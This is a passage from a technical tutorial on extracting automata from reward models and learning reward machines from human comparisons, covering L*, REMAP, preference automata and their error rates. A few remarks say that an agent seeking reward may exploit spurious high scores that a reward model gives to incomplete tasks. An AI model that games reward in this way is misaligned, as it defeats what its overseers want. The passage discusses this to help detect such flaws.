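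The new clause can fail in the ways described above. One false report of a spill leaves it violated for the rest of the run. If c means only that the robot was at the machine, a robot that leaves with an empty cup satisfies the whole formula, because it has nothing to spill.

To repair the reward model, the engineer needs new comparisons that separate spilling from speed, such as one between a slow robot that spills and a fast one that doesn't. Raters could also give "because it didn't spill" as the reason for their choice. No one has to build a separate spill detector, but the model's input must show the spill. Retraining may change how the network scores plants or the order of the visits, so the engineer has to repeat the earlier tests.

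Prob-IRM can automatically repair a machine whose verdicts don't match the outcomes, but it cannot add a missing proposition. Suppose a supervisor marks the spilled delivery as a failure and the full one as a success. Both runs have the same labels, so the program has to leave one outcome unexplained, as it would with a sensor error, whichever machine it learns. Someone has to add "spilled" to the list of propositions before the program can learn from the supervisor's correction.

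## Extracting an automaton from a trained reward model

A reward model with memory may have learned "coffee, then office", or something else that gives the same answers on the test comparisons. Its memory is a list of numbers, so an engineer can't tell which by reading it. But if a small automaton behaves like the model, the engineer can read and check the automaton instead. Many methods for finding such an automaton use L*, an algorithm Angluin published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987).

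### How L* works

L* learns an unknown automaton by asking a "teacher", which can be a person or a program, two types of question. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the proposed automaton misclassifies. Membership queries alone are never enough, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers, as lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out.

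The algorithm writes the answers into an observation table. Each row stands for a history $s$ and each column for a continuation $e$. The cell contains 1 if the automaton accepts $s$ followed by $e$, and 0 otherwise. Two histories that lead to the same memory state have identical rows, because the automaton gives the same result for both after any continuation. The upper part of the table holds a set $S$ of histories that represent the states found so far, and the lower part holds those histories extended by one label.

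L* can build an automaton from the table once it meets two conditions:

- It is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. Otherwise, some label leads to a state that the upper part doesn't represent, and L* moves that history up.
- It is consistent if any two histories in $S$ with the same row still have the same row after the same label $a$ extends both:

$$\text{row}(s_1)=\text{row}(s_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{row}(s_1a)=\text{row}(s_2a).$$

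If this fails, the two histories belong to different states, and L* adds a column that separates them.

Each distinct row in the upper part then becomes a state. The transition on label $a$ goes from the state for $s$ to the state whose row matches the row for $sa$. A state accepts if its row has a 1 in the column for the empty continuation.

### L* on the coffee goal

Suppose a recurrent network has learned to classify sequences of labels as successes or failures at the coffee task, and it answers the membership queries. The labels are c, o, d and n, where n marks a step with no other label.

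At first the table contains the empty history, its four extensions and one column, for the empty continuation. The network rejects all five sequences, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The sequence co is a counterexample. L* adds it and its prefix c to the upper part. The empty history and c now have the same row, 0, but adding o to each gives 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds a column for the continuation o:

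| Part | History | Stop here | Then o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | c | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | co | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | o, d, n | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | cc, cn | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | coc, coo, con | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | cd, cod | 0 | 0 |

This table is closed and consistent. Its three states are "no coffee" (00), "has coffee" (01) and "delivered" (11). But d has the same row as the empty history, so a robot that breaks a plant returns to "no coffee" and can still succeed.

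The counterexample dco reveals the mistake, because the proposed automaton accepts it and the network rejects it. L* adds d, dc and dco to the upper part. The empty history and d have the same row, but after c their rows are 01 and 00. They differ in the column for o, so L* adds a column for the continuation co:

| Part | History | Stop here | Then o | Then co | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | no coffee |
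| Upper | c | 0 | 1 | 1 | has coffee |
| Upper | co | 1 | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| Upper | d, dc, dco | 0 | 0 | 0 | plant broken |
| Lower | o, n | 0 | 0 | 1 | no coffee |
| Lower | cc, cn | 0 | 1 | 1 | has coffee |
| Lower | coc, coo, con | 1 | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| Lower | all others | 0 | 0 | 0 | plant broken |

This is the four-state automaton that a program would build from the written formula. L* needed 63 different membership queries and three equivalence queries to find it. That would be a lot of questions for a person, but a network can compute the answers almost instantly.

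The number of queries grows fairly slowly. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration* (2025) gives a bound for a version of L* that needs fewer queries to process each counterexample. With $\ell$ labels, $n$ states and counterexamples of length up to $m$, the bound is on the order of $\ell n^2+n\log m$ membership-type queries. For the coffee goal, this is about 70, ignoring constants.

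Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, give a computer-checked proof of what L* guarantees. If the goal is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* always stops, and its automaton never has more states than the smallest correct one. The automaton is certain to be correct only if the teacher never confirms a wrong proposal. Because of the limit on size, any wrong automaton that L* returns has too few states. If the teacher had missed dco, the engineer would have received a three-state automaton that can still accept a history in which a plant was broken.

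### Comparing the automaton with the network

A program answers a membership query by running the network on the sequence. An equivalence query is much harder, because the network and the automaton must agree on infinitely many sequences. The program can test random ones, but it may miss errors that matter. Suppose the network forgets about the coffee after 20 steps without a label. A robot in a large office could easily take 20 such steps, but if each step in a random sequence is equally likely to have any of the four labels (counting "no label" as one), the chance that 20 given steps all have no label is about one in a trillion.

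Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network's hidden states to guide the search. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as a state of a second, rough automaton. A program then follows the L* automaton and the rough one through the same sequences, shortest first. It looks for two kinds of conflict:

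- The network and the L* automaton classify a sequence differently. That sequence is a counterexample.
- Two histories lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. The program finds a continuation that should separate the two states and runs the network on both extended histories. Either the L* automaton is wrong about one of them, which gives a counterexample, or the region is too coarse and the program splits it.

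In the coffee example, the network's hidden states after d and after dc might fall in the same region, since the plant is broken in both cases. The three-state automaton puts d in "no coffee" and dc in "has coffee". The continuation o should separate these two states, so the program runs the network on do and dco. The network rejects both, so the automaton is wrong about dco, the counterexample used above.

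The method splits a region by training a small classifier to separate the conflicting hidden states. The first split creates up to about a thousand regions, because with too few the program may confirm a tiny, incorrect automaton. The engineer also supplies one accepted and one rejected sequence so that L* can't stop at an automaton that rejects everything.

All the counterexamples are genuine, because the program checks each one on the network. But when the search finds no more conflicts, Weiss and colleagues cannot guarantee that the L* automaton is equivalent to the network, because the rough automaton may have missed the same behaviour as the L* automaton.

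### Errors behind perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages, and recovered the correct automaton from each in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and recovered the exact automaton in 36 cases. In one case the program confirmed a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. An older method, which divides the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, often produced over 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

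Their guided search beat random testing on balanced parentheses, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. With a limit of 400 seconds, the automata it extracted from two networks matched the networks' classifications on 99.98% of the training sequences and handled brackets nested eight deep. With random testing, agreement was 87% and 94%, and the automata handled depths of only two and three. The guided search also found an unbalanced sequence that a network accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly.

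A network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues write that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

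L* never produced a usable automaton from the email network. After about three minutes, it proposed one with 134 states that was hardly better than chance at predicting the network's answers on the training set. The counterexamples were still useful because each one showed an actual mistake by the network, such as its answer on "25.net". In a reward model, a similar mistake could be giving a high score to a sequence of events that doesn't complete the task, which an agent might learn to exploit.

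### Extraction from transformers

A transformer keeps no running memory, so it isn't obvious what to divide into regions. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the output layer. They also extend L* to Moore machines, automata whose states each have an output from a fixed list instead of just "accept" or "reject". The table's cells then contain these outputs, and the rest of the algorithm barely changes.

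They trained small one-layer transformers on seven languages, three times each. For the six languages that the transformers could learn, they recovered the target machine in 17 of 18 runs. On the seventh language, whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, the transformers were right only on sequences shorter than those in training, and their accuracy was 46% near the end of sequences of length 100. The extraction still returned the correct odd-even machine in two of three runs, because it compared the machine with the transformer only on short sequences, where the transformer was right. An engineer who looked only at the machine would wrongly conclude that the transformer had learned the language.

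In another test, extraction revealed a gap in what the models had learned. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted sequences. Many of the target automata have a failure state with no way out, like "plant broken", and accepted sequences never enter it. For two of the languages, the extracted machines had no failure state and matched the transformers' predictions perfectly. The transformers had learned the wrong language, but they can still get a perfect score on sequence accuracy, a common measure that ignores everything after the first forbidden symbol. A reward model could have the same gap if its raters never saw a run with a broken plant.

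Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, take a detour through a second network. They train a recurrent network to imitate a BERT-type transformer, including its internal representation of each sequence, and then extract an automaton from the recurrent network. Agreement between automaton and transformer depended strongly on whether the transformer had learned the language:

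| Language | Transformer correct | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No three zeros in a row | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets nested at most four deep | 96% | 95% |
| Even number of zeros and of ones | 53% | 76% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 48% | 69% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Where a transformer had failed to learn the rule, the automaton had around 30 states, although these languages typically need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these transformers had memorised sequences instead. Adriaensen and Maene object that the intermediate recurrent network is unnecessary and that the automaton's states correspond to that network's memory instead of the transformer's.

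These transformers read strings made from only two or a few more different symbols. A language-model judge reads text drawn from perhaps 100,000 different tokens, so with ten states the $\ell n^2$ term alone would be ten million queries. An engineer would first have to reduce an agent's run to a short list of events, such as "user approved" and "email deleted", but the judge might react to wording that this list leaves out.

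### Networks that are easier to extract from

Engineers can also design a network whose memory is already close to that of an automaton. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, give the network a fixed number $k$ of learnable memory points $s_1,\dots,s_k$. At each step the network computes a provisional memory $u$ and replaces it with a weighted average of these points:

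$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{u\cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u\cdot s_j/\tau}},\qquad h=\sum_i \alpha_i s_i.$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ puts more of the network's weight on the closest point. If three points have similarities $u\cdot s_i$ of 4, 1 and 0, the closest one gets 94% of the weight at $\tau=1$ and 99.7% at $\tau=0.5$. Wang and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 0, the network's transitions become those of a finite automaton, provided the network has no other memory. To extract the automaton, a program runs the network on data, records which point has the most weight after each symbol, and keeps the most common transition for each pair of point and symbol.

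An ordinary recurrent network reached perfect training accuracy on five of the seven Tomita grammars within an hour. Wang and colleagues trained the modified version on those five and extracted the smallest correct automaton for each. The modified networks had 50 memory points available but used only as many as the automaton needed, and training them took about as long as training the ordinary network.

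They also applied the idea to LSTMs, which have a second memory, the cell state. After training on balanced brackets nested at most five deep, their best version made errors on 0.3% of sequences nested 10 to 20 deep, compared with 34% for an ordinary LSTM. Its regularised memory mostly used two points, "accept" and "reject", while the cell state held the count of open brackets. A two-state automaton extracted from those points would omit the count, the most important part of the model.

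### From verdicts to rewards

A reward model outputs real numbers, but L* requires exact matches between rows. If a model gives 2.97 points for one coffee delivery and 3.04 for another, L* treats the histories as different states. An engineer can round the outputs to levels such as 0 and 3, then extract a Moore machine.

The reward levels must be coarse enough to hide small irregularities but fine enough to keep real differences. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) has a mining example in which gold earns 1 and platinum 1.1, so rounding to whole numbers would make them equal. The paper handles noisy rewards with a machine that outputs random rewards instead of fixed numbers. This suits an environment whose rewards vary by chance, but a trained network normally gives the same sequence the same score every time. Its errors are therefore systematic, and repeating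 a query doesn't average them out.

A reward model trained on comparisons also has no natural threshold between success and failure, because only differences between its scores matter. The engineer has to choose a reference score, such as that of a robot that stands still.

The number of states needed also depends on whether the program extracts the reward for each step or the running total. Suppose the model gives 3 points for every delivery, and the robot has to fetch new coffee each time. Three states are enough for the step rewards: "no coffee", "has coffee" and "just delivered". The running total keeps growing, from 3 to 6 to 9, so a finite automaton would need new states after every delivery.

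A weighted automaton can represent this total. Instead of being in one state, it keeps a list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix for each label. Let the list be $(p,q,t)$, where $p$ is 1 if the robot has no coffee, $q$ is 1 if it has coffee, and $t$ is the total. The matrices for the coffee machine and the office are

$$A_c=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_o=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&3\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

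Starting from $(1,0,0)$, the sequence co gives $(0,1,0)$ and then $(1,0,3)$. A second delivery gives $(1,0,6)$.

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) extracts such automata from networks with real-valued outputs. It keeps the queries of L* but answers the equivalence query using a regression from the network's hidden states to the automaton's lists of numbers. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022) groups similar network outputs into states without using queries, then estimates the transition weights by counting how often each word leads from one group to another.

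Weighted automata are harder to check than finite ones. A program can always determine whether a finite automaton with rewards on its states ever reaches a given reward, but no algorithm can decide for every weighted automaton whether some sequence scores above a given limit.

### From positions to labels

L* makes queries about symbol sequences such as co, but a robot's reward model may take positions or video as input. Extraction then needs a labelling function, which *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) calls a symbol grounding function.

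Extraction also needs the reverse step, in which a program turns each label sequence into a trajectory the model can score. On the office floor, no trajectory has the labels co, since the robot needs two steps between the coffee machine and the office. The program could give the model a trajectory in which the robot jumps from one square to the other, but the training data contained no such jumps, so the score would be unreliable. If the program instead rejects every impossible sequence, the automaton also has to represent the layout of the floor, which takes extra states. Leaving the table cells for impossible sequences blank would be better, but standard L* needs every cell filled.

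Many trajectories can also have the same labels. Two routes might both give cnno, but the reward model might give a higher score to the one that keeps well away from the plants. The membership query then has no single answer. An engineer can score several trajectories for each label sequence. If the scores differ widely, the model uses something that the labels leave out, which might be a real preference, such as not spilling the coffee, or a spurious one.

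### When the automaton keeps growing

L* is certain to stop only if the network's behaviour is regular, and the behaviour of a network that can count may not be. In the bracket experiments, every automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one level. This pattern suggests that the network had learned to count. The automata for the email network also needed more and more states, but the counterexamples followed no such pattern, which suggests that the network had not learned the rule. Examining the counterexamples as well as the number of states therefore helps an engineer distinguish the two cases.

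Some history-dependent rewards need large automata even when the reward model is correct. In the Timer task of Early and colleagues, a finite automaton needs about 50 states just to count the steps before the treasure becomes worth visiting. Their network represented time as a curve in its two-dimensional memory. For the Charger task, an engineer would have to choose how many charge levels the automaton distinguishes.

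A limit on time or the number of states stops the automaton from growing. Weiss and colleagues use such limits because some extractions otherwise exceed 30,000 states, and they return the last automaton that L* proposed. For the bracket networks, that automaton was a good approximation up to a certain nesting depth. A coffee automaton cut off this way might be right only for runs with up to eight deliveries.

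### What a check of the automaton proves

A model checker can prove that the extracted automaton never rewards a robot that has broken a plant. This doesn't prove the same about the reward model, because the two may disagree on untested sequences even if they agree on many random ones. An agent that searches for high scores may find the sequences where they disagree.

Extraction is more useful for finding mistakes in a reward model than for certifying that it has none, because a mistake can be confirmed with a single trajectory. If the automaton gives a high reward after a plant is broken, a program can find the shortest sequence that leads there and run the reward model on a matching trajectory. If the model also scores it highly, the mistake is real, no matter how poorly the automaton matches the model elsewhere.

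Even an automaton that agrees perfectly with the reward model would only show what the model rewards, and the model may be wrong, as the transformers trained only on accepted sequences were. People still have to judge whether the automaton describes what they want, although a few named states are much easier to judge than a list of numbers.

### Inspecting the automaton or training on it

An engineer who trusts the extracted automaton could use it as the reward and discard the network. The agent could then learn on the product of the environment and the automaton, updating its estimates for every automaton state after each step. Any property proved about the automaton would hold for the reward the agent receives, unless the labels are wrong. The agent could no longer exploit strange scores the network gives unfamiliar inputs.

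But the automaton would lose whatever the network had learned about qualities that have no label, such as spilled coffee. Extraction mistakes would also become part of the goal, and if L* stops too early, the automaton will be too simple. Before training on the automaton, an engineer should test it on held-out human comparisons, because once it replaces the network, matching people's judgments matters more than matching the network's. If the automaton predicts people's choices clearly worse than the network does, it is safer to use it only for inspection.

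There is little evidence on which option works better. No published study appears to have extracted an automaton from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Early and colleagues came close when they ran hand-designed trajectories through their model to see whether its memory changed as it should. But they didn't extract an automaton, and their labels came from a program rather than people.

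*RLAF* (2025) starts with an automaton instead of extracting one. The automaton ranks trajectories, a reward model learns from the rankings, and an agent trains on the learned reward. This setup could be a good test of extraction because the correct automaton is known. If the reward model had a memory, a researcher could extract an automaton from it and compare that automaton with the original. The researcher could then replace the original automaton's rankings with human ones and see how much worse the extraction becomes.

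Another option is to learn the automaton directly from comparisons, without first training a reward network, as REMAP does in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023).

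## Learning an automaton directly from comparisons

People who can't write down the coffee automaton can still say which of two runs went better. REMAP learns an automaton from such comparisons. It follows L*, except that the teacher says which of two sequences is better, or that they are equally good, instead of saying whether one sequence succeeds.

### A table of unknown values

L* fills each cell of its table with a 0 or a 1. A comparison doesn't provide a value, so in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* each cell starts with a variable that stands for the sequence's unknown value. The program then takes three steps:

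- It sorts the sequences in the table from worst to best, using the teacher's answers as the comparisons of an ordinary sorting algorithm.
- Whenever two sequences are equally good, it merges their variables into one. The coffee goal has two output values, 0 and 1, so at most two variables remain.
- It builds states from matching rows, as L* does, and a constraint solver picks a value for each variable that respects the order.

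For the coffee goal, the first table contains the empty history, c, o, d and n. All five are failures, so the teacher calls them equally good and a single variable $x$ fills the table. The automaton has one state, and $x$ could still be 0 or 1. If the solver picks 0, the automaton rejects everything, and the teacher returns the counterexample co with its true value, 1. The program adds co and its prefix c, sorts the new sequences, and finds that co, coc, coo and con are better than the rest. These four share a second variable $y$, which must be larger than $x$, so $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 1.

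From here the table develops as it did under L*, with $x$ in place of 0 and $y$ in place of 1. The third proposed automaton is correct. If the solver had picked 1 at the start, the first automaton would have accepted everything, and correcting it would have taken one more equivalence query.

In general, each counterexample reveals a missing state or settles the value of one more variable. With $n$ states and $k$ output values, REMAP therefore needs at most $n+k-1$ equivalence queries, which is 5 for the coffee goal. With $\ell$ labels and counterexamples of length up to $m$, the number of different sequences to sort is at most

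$$\big(n+m(n+k-1)\big)(1+\ell)\,n=(4+3\cdot 5)(1+4)\cdot 4=380.$$

The run above sorts only 63 sequences. This takes at least 62 comparisons, because each new sequence needs at least one linking it to the others. With two output values, 62 are also enough if the program compares each new sequence with one it knows to be a success. The counting argument gave a minimum of 34 yes-or-no answers for an automaton of this size, so 62 is not excessive.

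### What the simulated teacher supplied

The researchers tested REMAP on 14 tasks, four on an office floor and ten in a crafting game. A program that held the true reward machine acted as the teacher. When the teacher checked each proposed machine exactly, REMAP always found the right one. When the teacher checked random sequences instead, using more sequences per check made REMAP right more often, and agents trained on the learned machines lost less reward. Sorting $N$ sequences took about $0.21\,N\ln N$ comparisons, or roughly 1,460 for 1,000 sequences, where L* would have used 1,000 membership queries.

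A simulated teacher answered all of these queries, and people would answer some of them differently. For example, the 63 coffee sequences include dcodco, in which the robot breaks two plants, and n, in which it does nothing. The teacher rates them equally good because both are failures, but most people would prefer the robot that did nothing. That preference creates a third level of quality, so the solver finds no solution if the program allows only the values 0 and 1.

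The simulated teacher also assigned each sequence the output of its final state, which for a reward machine is the reward for the last step. If the machine gives a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 afterwards, the teacher ranks co above con, although con is the same delivery followed by one more step. A person judging whole runs would probably consider the two equally good.

Conflicting answers do more damage. Suppose a rater misses the order of events and calls a success and a failure equally good. The program merges $x$ and $y$, and every earlier answer that put a success above a failure now requires a number to be larger than itself. A rater who makes a mistake in 1% of comparisons has a 54% chance of getting all 62 right, and one who makes a mistake in 10% has about a 0.1% chance. Asking each question nine times and taking the majority would raise the 0.1% to about 95%, but it would take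 558 answers and works only if the mistakes are independent, which they won't be if the rater has misunderstood the task. The researchers leave inconsistent answers to future work. Parac and colleagues' method for learning a machine from experience can leave some noisy examples unexplained, and a similar allowance for comparisons would be a natural first step.

The equivalence queries are hard for people too. The $i$-th random check must cover at least

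$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)$$

sequences to guarantee, with probability $1-\delta$, that the final machine misjudges at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of sequences like those in the checks. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 369 sequences for the first check and 647 for the fifth, or 2,540 for all five. The teacher has to know the true value of each one, since a counterexample comes with its value. These are exactly the absolute judgements that comparisons were meant to avoid. (The paper also defines weaker feedback, such as "the value is not 0", but its guarantees assume the full value.)

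An earlier method still requires some absolute answers but is designed to require fewer. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) let the learner choose between membership queries, which ask whether a run succeeds, and preference queries, which ask which of two runs is better. They assume that people never prefer a failure to a success. A preference for run $A$ over run $B$ therefore rules out only the case where $B$ succeeds and $A$ fails. But if $B$ is already known to be a success, the same answer shows that $A$ is one too. Mixing the two types of query often reduced the number of membership queries.

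### Order without distance

Even perfect comparisons can leave the goal unfinished. Suppose a robot can deliver no coffee, cold coffee or hot coffee. One reward machine gives these outcomes 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1 and 10. The two machines agree on every comparison between runs, but they can lead to different behaviour. A fast route gives an even chance of hot coffee or none, and a slow route always delivers cold coffee:

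| Values of the three outcomes | Fast route, on average | Slow route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0, 1, 10 | 5 | 1 | fast |

The fast route is worth taking under the first machine only if it succeeds more than half the time, while under the second a success rate just above 10% is enough. Comparisons between single runs cannot show which machine is right, no matter how many are collected.

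REMAP gets its numbers from two sources besides the comparisons: the list of possible output values, which the program has from the start, and the true values that come with counterexamples. If the list is 0, 1, 2 and people distinguish three levels, the order determines every value, but only because somebody chose those numbers in advance. The paper also defines a weaker standard, which requires only that a machine rank every pair of sequences correctly, and both coffee machines would meet it. The problem disappears for goals with only two outcomes, because any two numbers in the right order rank policies by their probability of success.

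The Bradley-Terry model infers the distance between two options from how consistently people choose one over the other. If nearly everyone picks hot coffee over cold, the model puts a large gap between them, although few of those people might risk getting no coffee for a chance at hot coffee. A more direct way to measure the distance is to ask about such a gamble, for example whether someone would rather have cold coffee for certain or a 30% chance of hot coffee and otherwise none.

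In *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024), who also developed REMAP, propose learning automata with numerical outputs from constraints in general, not only comparisons. They argue that constraints can be easier to provide than exact values.

### Ranks that need not be comparable

Sorting requires every pair of sequences to be either ordered or tied. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) also allow the answer "incomparable". They learn a preference automaton, mentioned earlier, which has partially ordered ranks instead of rewards. Runs that end in states of the same rank are equally good.

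One example is a bee robot that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other type. The worst outcome is pollinating nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Two outcomes lie in between: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two types without starting with tulips. The supervisor does not rank these two against each other.

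The learner does not choose the questions here. It receives a fixed set of comparisons and looks for the smallest automaton that agrees with all of them. Rahmani and Fu prove that this is NP-complete, in the form of the question whether an automaton with at most $k$ states exists. Checking a proposed automaton is easy, since a program only has to run the compared sequences through it. To show that finding one is hard, they start from an older problem already known to be hard, finding the smallest ordinary automaton that accepts one list of sequences and rejects another. They turn the two lists into comparisons:

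- any two sequences on the "accept" list are equally good;
- any two sequences on the "reject" list are equally good;
- every sequence on the "accept" list is better than every sequence on the "reject" list.

A preference automaton that fits these comparisons gives all the accepted sequences one rank and all the rejected sequences another. Making the states with the first rank accepting turns it into an ordinary automaton of the same size. An ordinary automaton can also be turned into a preference automaton this way, so a fast method for learning from comparisons would also quickly solve the older problem of learning from accepted and rejected sequences.

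### Merging histories

Rahmani and Fu therefore use a faster method that is guaranteed to succeed only in some cases. The program first groups sequences that the answers show to be equally good, either directly or through a chain of answers, and gives each group a rank. It then builds a tree with one state for every beginning of a compared sequence. It goes through the tree from short histories to long ones and tries to merge each state with an earlier one. If two states merge, the states they reach on the same label must merge too. The program rejects the whole merge if it would combine two different ranks.

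Three comparisons are enough to see this on the coffee goal. Suppose a rater says that co and cno are equally good, that c and o are equally good, and that co is better than o. The first two sequences form a "good" group and the other two a "bad" group. The program then works through the tree:

| History | Merge with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| c | empty history | rejected, because the label o would lead to both o (bad) and co (good) |
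| o | empty history | accepted |
| cn | empty history | rejected, because the label o would lead to both o (bad) and cno (good) |
| cn | c | accepted, and co merges with cno |
| co | empty history or c | rejected, because the ranks differ |

The three remaining states are "no coffee", "has coffee" and "delivered". In the learned automaton, an ordinary step doesn't make the robot lose its coffee, although nobody stated this rule. The automaton has no transition for a broken plant because no comparison contained one.

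The method is certain to find the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons meet four conditions:

1. The compared sequences begin, between them, with the shortest history leading to each state and with every extension of those histories by one label. For the four-state coffee automaton, that makes 17 histories, including the empty one.
2. For any such shortest history and any of these 17 that lead to different states, some continuation gives results that the answers rank differently or declare incomparable.
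3. At least one compared sequence ends in each state.
4. The answers, together with whatever follows from them, give the correct relation between any two compared sequences.

Nobody can check these conditions without knowing the correct automaton, so in practice the guarantee can't confirm a particular result.

The experiment with the bee robot shows how many comparisons it takes to meet them by chance. A program generated random sequences and answered the comparisons from the true automaton. For each size there were ten samples, and each sequence met either a third or half of the others:

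| Sequences | Correct automata, a third compared | Correct automata, half compared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 700 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Average computation time was at most about 40 seconds, but the method needs far more answers than people could give. Comparing half of the pairs among 200 sequences takes at least 10,000 answers, whereas the studies with human raters described earlier used a few hundred. Most of these answers are redundant. A program that compared each new sequence with one representative of every rank found so far would need fewer than 800 answers for the same 200 sequences. Rahmani and Fu name this kind of active questioning as their next step. Their current program has to start over whenever it receives a new comparison.

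In the experiment with a third of the pairs, only the fourth condition ever failed for samples of 300 sequences or more. If two successful runs were never compared, either directly or through a chain of answers, the method treats them as incomparable, gives them different ranks and does not merge their states. Missing answers can therefore make the automaton too large.

Real raters would bring a further difficulty, because "equally good" and "I can't say" feel similar, but "equally good" merges two groups while "I can't say" keeps them apart. One mistaken "equally good" between a success and a failure merges the two ranks, as in REMAP. Rahmani and Fu assume that every answer comes from a true preference automaton, and they did not test their method with errors or human raters.

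### Asking about the run that matters

REMAP needs a teacher who can find counterexamples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, from November 2026, removes that requirement for goals written in LTLf. Its program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far. It takes the smallest as its current guess, picks another from the list, and searches for a run that satisfies only one of the two. The teacher says only whether this run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, along with any others it contradicts. If no such run exists, the program drops the second formula without asking the teacher.

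One target is that after every pickup a delivery must follow before the next pickup:

$$G(\text{pickup}\rightarrow X(\neg\text{pickup}\ U\ \text{deliver})).$$

At one point, the program's guess required only that some delivery follow each pickup. The run "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies that guess but not the target, so rejecting that run was enough for the program to replace its guess with the right formula.

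The researchers used 36 target formulas, 20 of them over arbitrary sequences and 16 in four standard environments, including an office floor. They tested the program five times on each target, and it found a correct formula every time. It needed an average of 16.2 answers for arbitrary sequences and 12.5 in the environments, including the ten runs that the teacher judged at the start. The largest targets took 20.9 answers on average, although the program generated up to 5.1 million candidate formulas for them. The program was given the size of the target to within one symbol, and allowing one more symbol raised the time for a large target from about 8 seconds to over a minute.

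Each of these queries yields a verdict on one run instead of a comparison, so the answers don't rank successful runs. Experiments with them also suggest that it is risky to replace the search for a disagreement with random tests, as the sampling version of REMAP does. In one variant, the program compared its guess with only three rival formulas at a time, and in the environments it stopped with a wrong formula in 135 of 320 learning trials. Testing each wrong formula on 300 random runs exposed only 21 of them. The formulas that passed were wrong on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs, but an agent that searches for reward does not behave randomly and may encounter those errors more often.

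The teacher can also give hints in plain language, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of answers by up to 16% when the program used them to narrow the search. Incorrect hints were harmless if they only changed the order in which the program considered rival formulas, but when the program used them to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

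A program gave all the answers and hints. A wrong verdict would be worse than a wrong hint, because it would permanently remove the correct formula from the list. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of judging 16 runs without a mistake.

Methods that allow the teacher's preferences to change are only starting to appear. *PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, extends L* so that both the proposed automaton and the source of preferences can change as queries accumulate, but its automata are policies for playing games rather than descriptions of a goal.

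### Watching an agent instead of asking

A learner can also infer the memory from what a skilled agent does. When the coffee robot moves left on its first visit to (4, 6) and down on its second, something it remembers must have changed. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) collect pairs of histories after which an agent acts differently in the same place. The two histories in each pair must lead to different states of the reward machine. A solver finds the smallest machine that meets these requirements, and a further step finds rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

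Histories of length $|S|u^2$ are provably always long enough to recover the machine, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u$ is the largest number of machine states to consider. For the office floor with up to four machine states, that is 1,728 steps. Much shorter histories can suffice. On a 16-square grid where the agent patrols four rooms, six-step histories were enough.

Comparisons can reveal differences that behaviour doesn't show. In one task, a robot has to stack blocks in two configurations without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step afterwards. If it passes through the forbidden configuration, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and an observer sees no difference. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fit the behaviour, and the smallest one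 doesn't separate success from failure. A single comparison between the two runs would have shown that they differ.

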